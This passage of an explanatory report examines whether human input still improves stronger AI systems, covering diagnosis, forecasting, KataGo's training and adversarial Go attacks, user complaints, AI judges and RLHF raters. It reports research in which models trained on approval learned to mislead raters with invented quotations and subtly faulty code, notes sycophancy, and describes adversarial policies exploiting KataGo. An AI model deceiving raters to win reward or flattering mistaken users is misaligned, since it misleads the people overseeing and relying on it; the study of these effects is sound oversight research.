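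On the neuroscience test, the benefit was no longer reliable when the rule ignored confidence. The researchers also deliberately kept the accuracy gap small. They used the test items on which people came closest to the models, and chose not to use stronger models because "a vastly superior teammate may hinder complementarity". Their results show that people can improve a system more accurate than they are, but don't establish that this usually happens.

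### Physicians and language models

The largest test of a fixed rule is in medical diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals, with 40,762 responses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Physicians could list one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model listed five.

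The rule gives a diagnosis one point if a source ranks it first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight for the source's accuracy, then adds them up across sources. The researchers estimated the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 1.3 (0.5 from the model and 0.8 from the physician), so the clot ranks first.

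Four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results, with the weakest model improving the most and the best model the least. Adding more physicians improved the results further. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, but they still did better with human input.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to differences in errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34–54% of cases, and in 30–38% of those a typical physician had listed it, usually in first place. Their figures imply roughly this division for the model that missed the fewest:

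| | Physician listed it | Physician missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed it | 41% | 25% |
| Model missed it | 10% | 24% |

If the errors had been independent, the bottom-left figure would have been about 17%, so physicians and models did tend to fail on the same cases. But when a physician and a model were both wrong, they rarely put the same wrong diagnosis first. Two models did so more often. With over 80,000 disorders to choose from, wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, while correct answers match. Yes-or-no questions lack this protection, because two parties who are both wrong always give the same answer.

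The experiment probably overstates what physicians would add in a clinic today. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, and the researchers regard the gains as an upper limit. The models are also at least two generations out of date. If a newer model missed the diagnosis in only 10% of cases and a physician still caught 30% of those, the physician could add at most three percentage points instead of ten. The cases that a better model misses are probably also harder, which would lower the share a physician catches.

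### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of whether people can still help, because AI systems have recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating from them.

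*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. About a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so pooling many weaker bots with the best ones clearly lowered the score.

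Whether a group of people is weaker than an AI system depends on how they work together. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that an average of language models' forecasts had about twice the error of a live prediction market, where traders with relevant knowledge keep reacting to news and to each other. Such a market is harder to beat than a panel of volunteers who each answer once.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with prices from such a market, using weights fitted to past questions. On the questions where the market was more accurate, the combination gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. On those where the AI was more accurate, adding the market made the forecasts slightly worse than the AI's own. The prices may have contained little information that the AI's forecasts lacked, and errors in the fitted weights would then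 have outweighed the benefit of including the prices.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), experts and 20 language models assessed new ventures before the outcomes were known. The combined assessments of the best expert and the best model had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than that of the model alone. Larger groups also did worse than the best model. But the researchers used the results to identify that model. Someone choosing in advance might have picked a worse one, and averaging a group's assessments protects against that.

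There is little evidence that human input still improves the best forecasting systems, though these studies used older systems or simple ways of combining forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that superforecasters and AI work better together than either does alone, but the company has a commercial interest in human forecasts. A benefit from combining them is plausible while the two are about equally accurate. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, their average has 10% less error variance than either. Good tests of such combinations with late-2026 systems are hard to find.

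### Why the designs disagree

The benefit of adding human judgement depends heavily on whether the person or a fixed rule weighs it against the AI's. Suppose an AI and a person answer yes-or-no questions with the accuracy of the senior and junior analysts, 90% and 70%, and independent errors. The AI is then right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. To improve on it, the person has to be nearly four times as likely to overrule it in a disagreement when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who is poor at the task will struggle to do that. A fixed rule can learn from past cases to give the person little weight except when they are confident, which limits the harm done by a person who knows little.

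That advantage depends on the rule. The venture tournament didn't use learned weights like these. In Shi and colleagues' experiment on supervising AI, rules that mostly compared confidence brought no gain on average. A rule also needs past cases that resemble the new ones and have known answers, and a hospital that changes its AI model every few months may not have many.

A person who has seen the AI's answer may also have less to contribute. A physician who would have thought of a blood clot may settle for pneumonia after reading the model's list, and then neither proposes the right diagnosis. This would explain why people did worse with one-way advice than with no advice on every question the AI got wrong. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' study never saw the models' lists, so the rule used their original opinions. People who converse with a model see its answers but can question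 them.

The gap in ability between people and AI systems limits both designs. The clearest gains from fixed rules come from experiments that paired people with machines of fairly similar accuracy, and many of those machines are now obsolete. As systems improve, people who look at the same information will have fewer mistakes to correct and will be wrong more often when they overrule the system.

People may keep an advantage where they have different information from the models. In the diagnosis experiment, physicians and models read identical text, so any gain had to come from interpreting it differently. A physician in a clinic can also examine the patient, and may notice something nobody has written down.

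## Human feedback in training and correcting systems that outperform people

A physician who notices something can improve one diagnosis, but if developers use what people notice to retrain a system, every later answer may improve. Go is a good game for studying this effect because programs have beaten the best human players since 2016 and the rules determine who has won.

### Go programs that did without people

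Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million of these games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

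AlphaGo Zero also had a much better neural network, so the score doesn't show how much the human examples mattered. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Self-play can evidently make a program stronger than imitation can, though human examples might still be a good starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but used human games and hand-built inputs, is a closer test of that. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

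AlphaGo Zero could learn without people because every finished game had a winner, which gave it a reliable label. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred new ones. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early. A program that learns only from its own games can also remain weak in positions those games rarely reach.

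### Positions that people pointed out

KataGo, an open-source program stronger than AlphaGo, also learned by playing itself. It had trouble with the "flying dagger", a corner opening full of traps that takes its name from the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, KataGo's creator David Wu (posting as lightvector, 2021) described some lines of this opening as blind spots for programs that train without help.

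In 2020 Wu began adding positions from human games and other outside sources to KataGo's training. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, this material made up 5% to 10% of the data. KataGo still played both sides of every practice game, but some games started from an outside position, and others included a "hint" that made the program search more deeply into a move that might be unexpectedly good.

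Wu hoped that the new networks would handle the flying dagger much better, but warned that they might be slightly weaker in games against earlier versions. The results of using outside data are described as "mixed" in KataGo's training history. One of the largest networks had a rating of 1,687 before the change and stayed between 1,680 and 1,698 over the next four weeks. Those ratings come from games between versions of KataGo, which are a poor test of whether a blind spot has been corrected, because two programs that share one will seldom exploit it.

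In 2022, researchers found a more serious weakness by training another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. According to the abstract of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although Scientific American reports that human amateurs could beat the attacking program. It gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that loops around a smaller enemy group and joins up with itself. KataGo then misjudges which of the two groups will survive, and loses the loop.

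A weak program found this trick, and people then worked out the general idea behind it and used it themselves. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo in 2022. The changelog of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says that one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

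From December 2022, KataGo's training included hand-written positions with loops of this kind. They began as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined how well this worked. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, but attackers with further training could still beat it:

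| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo became harder to beat after May 2023. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

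Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. With enough search, the final defender beat nearly every attacker it had met in training. A new attacker then won 81% of games against it using yet another kind of loop, and training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against.

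In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But it seems to need examples of nearly every variation, while a person can often grasp the idea from a few. A network with a very different design had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that plays only itself has an opponent with the same misconceptions.

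### People show where to look, and play settles who is right

People helped KataGo by supplying positions, and KataGo learned from what happened when it played on from them. They didn't have to show that their own judgments of the positions were correct. Suppose Go players nominate 100 positions that they think the program misjudges, and they are right about ten. A program trained on their verdicts would learn ten corrections and 90 new mistakes. If it plays the positions out instead, it can learn the ten corrections and waste only some computing time on the rest.

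Wu applied the same method to problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection of Go problems from the early 1700s. The position is so unusual that Wu calls a normal Go program "basically hopeless" at it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that about 70% of the practice games for a special version of KataGo started from the problem. Five-sixths of these began partway through earlier human solutions or lines that the program itself preferred. KataGo could still find that the human solutions it started from were wrong.

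About halfway through a week of training, KataGo produced promising moves that Wu hadn't seen in human analyses. Volunteers then trained it for months more and studied its moves by hand. The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021) describes ideas from one of them, an amateur named Joachim, that exposed gaps in the 2019 version. One idea led to a triple ko, an endless repetition that leaves the game without a result, and the program did not avoid it. A version with more training confirmed another of Joachim's assessments and found a threat he had missed. An earlier page, Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2019), calls one of his moves "an unexpected blind spot".

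Wu told Go Magic that, at least for a while, people and KataGo together were a little better than either alone. This is a participant's impression, and nobody measured how much KataGo would have improved with the same extra training but no human ideas.

Playing out a Go position doesn't always show which side should win. If KataGo can't find the winning reply, the side with the winning position will lose, and the program will learn from the wrong result. The hints probably helped because they made the program examine moves it would otherwise have dismissed. Still, Go has a great advantage over most of the work people give to language models, because a game ends with a score.

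### Complaints from users

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether complaints help when there is no score. They took 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a command that should delete inactive accounts loses its last few words and deletes every account.

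Gemini also wrote a complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. Two models then revised the answers with and without the complaint. The large one was Gemini 3 Flash again, and the small one was a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public collections of chatbot conversations. These are the shares of problems that the models fixed:

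| | Large model, no feedback | Large model, with feedback | Small model, no feedback | Small model, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

The paper's detailed tables give slightly different figures for the small model on planted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%. The large model's gain was twice as big on real complaints as on planted errors. A strong model can often spot a planted error alone, because the error contradicts something in the question or in common knowledge, but it may be unable to guess what a real user found unsatisfactory.

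Specific complaints were more useful than vague ones. The large model's success rate rose by about 9 points when the complaint explained how to fix the error, about 6 when it only named the problem, and about 3 when it only said the answer was wrong. The corresponding gains for the small model were about 32, 17 and 10 points.

The planted-error test favours feedback because almost every answer in it contained an error. A model that changed its answer after every complaint would do well on this test, but it would be sycophantic when the user was mistaken. The results show what models can do with a justified complaint, but not whether they can tell it from an unjustified one.

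### Corrections that an AI judge missed

Some researchers had earlier concluded that users' complaints were too noisy to be of much use. In 2025, for example, Liu and colleagues found that answers rewritten from scratch scored higher than answers rewritten with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wondered whether the problem was the scoring, which another AI model usually does.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared two revisions of the same answer, one made with the user's complaint and one without. On real conversations, it preferred the large model's revision made without the complaint 55.4% of the time and the one made with it 32.5%. The rest were ties. A developer who looked only at these numbers would conclude that using the complaints made the answers worse.

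That preference isn't always a mistake. If both revisions fix the problem, the one made without feedback may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge preferred the corrected answer this often:

| | Planted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's revisions | 54.6% | 34% |
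| Small model's revisions | 80.8% | 54% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model that can't find an error also has trouble seeing that someone else has corrected it. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

Those errors may have been harder for any judge, so the 15-point gap doesn't prove that the judge and the reviser share a particular blind spot. Either way, feedback helps most when the model can't find the error alone, and an AI judge of similar ability is least reliable in those cases. Style also seemed to distract the judge. Revisions made without feedback were more likely to change the tone or formatting, and less likely to change the facts, logic or completeness, than revisions made with it.

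The judge's mistakes are much easier to establish for planted errors than for real complaints. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and the researchers compared a sample of its decisions with human annotators' decisions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

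Because agreement was so weak, the rise from 70% to 89% on real complaints is a rough estimate. The 34% in the last table is even less certain, because the researchers used the same unreliable decisions to select the cases. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices between two answers that both failed or both succeeded.

The researchers mention several other limits. Planting errors in creative writing worked only 59.4% of the time, so the main results leave creative writing out. People found the long answers too hard to compare in pairs, so the judge's preferences couldn't be checked against human ones. Even the annotators who checked individual fixes couldn't be sure that a revision hadn't introduced a new error. The models only revised their answers. The researchers expect the findings to hold for training too, but didn't test this.

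### Raters who can't check the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. Paid raters often have to judge whether an answer is right without the kind of evidence a user has after seeing a program crash, so a persuasive wrong answer may earn as much reward as a correct one.

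Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. One model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Another model wrote short programs, and raters had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers compared how often raters accepted wrong answers before and after the model's training:

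| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate than before. Raters didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. Some arguments supported a wrong answer with invented quotations and statistics. The faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

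However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but the table is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

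The "before" column is probably more trustworthy, because it describes the models before the disputed training. In that column, raters still accepted 30% to 47% of these wrong answers. They were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for correct judgements, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

Under RLHF, the system produces the answers that people rate, so it can learn which mistakes they overlook. More ratings of the same kind won't fix this, because raters will overlook the same mistakes. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly leave out this problem, because nothing the student writes can change the supervisor's labels.

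### Giving raters help from AI

One remedy is to let an AI system help the raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models. People and an AI system, both able to search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI system ran 50 times per sentence and gave the most common verdict, and the share of valid runs that agreed with it served as its confidence:

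| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 on which the AI was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |

Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones, though a range of cut-offs worked. The result is more encouraging than Shi and colleagues' findings with similar rules. Here, the AI's confidence was fairly accurate, and people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences the AI found hard.

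The researchers then gave people ten kinds of AI help. When people saw the AI's verdict, reasoning or confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI found helped them when the AI was right, without hurting them when it was wrong. With this kind of help on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people judged about 85% of those sentences correctly, compared with 71% without help.

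A rater can check a quotation from a reliable source but can only accept or reject a verdict given without one. KataGo benefited from human positions for much the same reason, although with quotations the stronger party pointed out where to look and the weaker one decided.

As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the AI's verdicts and explanations made them less accurate. The correct answers in this experiment came from people who had judged the sentences more carefully, so it shows how to help ordinary raters do what better raters could already do. That is an easier problem than checking work that nobody can evaluate.

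AI critiques, which point out possible faults in an answer, have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues cite OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code. It did this better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

People who see the same critique may also make the same mistakes. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) warns that critiques may anchor people's judgement, and describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading an AI-generated critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could be due to chance.

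Agreement of this kind can make a panel look more reliable than it is. If four raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their scores reduces the error variance by 75%. If a shared critique raises the correlation between their errors to 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 15%. Asking raters for an opinion before they see the critique would at least preserve what each noticed alone.

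### Feedback on facts and feedback on wishes

Everyone in these rating experiments was judging a fact and could be wrong about it, but much of what users tell a chatbot is about what they want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model has no grounds to dispute this, but the original recipe wasn't wrong either, and training a model on the complaint might lead it to give everyone vegan recipes.

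The researchers therefore had a model pick out the complaints that should apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. So about half of these real complaints may have been reasonable but unsuitable for training a model that serves other people.

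A single message can contain both a preference and a factual claim. Suppose a user writes, "Make it vegan, and use parmesan instead of the ham." Only the user can decide whether the dish should be vegan, but the message also implies that parmesan is vegan. Parmesan is a cheese, so a model that follows the whole instruction won't produce a vegan dish. The off-switch game gives a machine a reason to ask people about their preferences, but no reason to accept their factual claims.

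Simple ratings make it hard to separate a user's preferences from their factual judgements. A user may choose one answer over another because they like its tone, which is up to them, or because they believe a false statement in it, and the rating is the same either way. Developers could ask about the two separately, check the factual judgements against evidence, and accept people's stated preferences.

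Even in Go, self-play can't determine what people should want from a program. Training KataGo on unusual positions may make it harder to trick but slightly weaker in ordinary games. Its developers could measure this trade-off over millions of games, but they would still have to decide whether it was worth making. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up more ordinary strength than the developers were.
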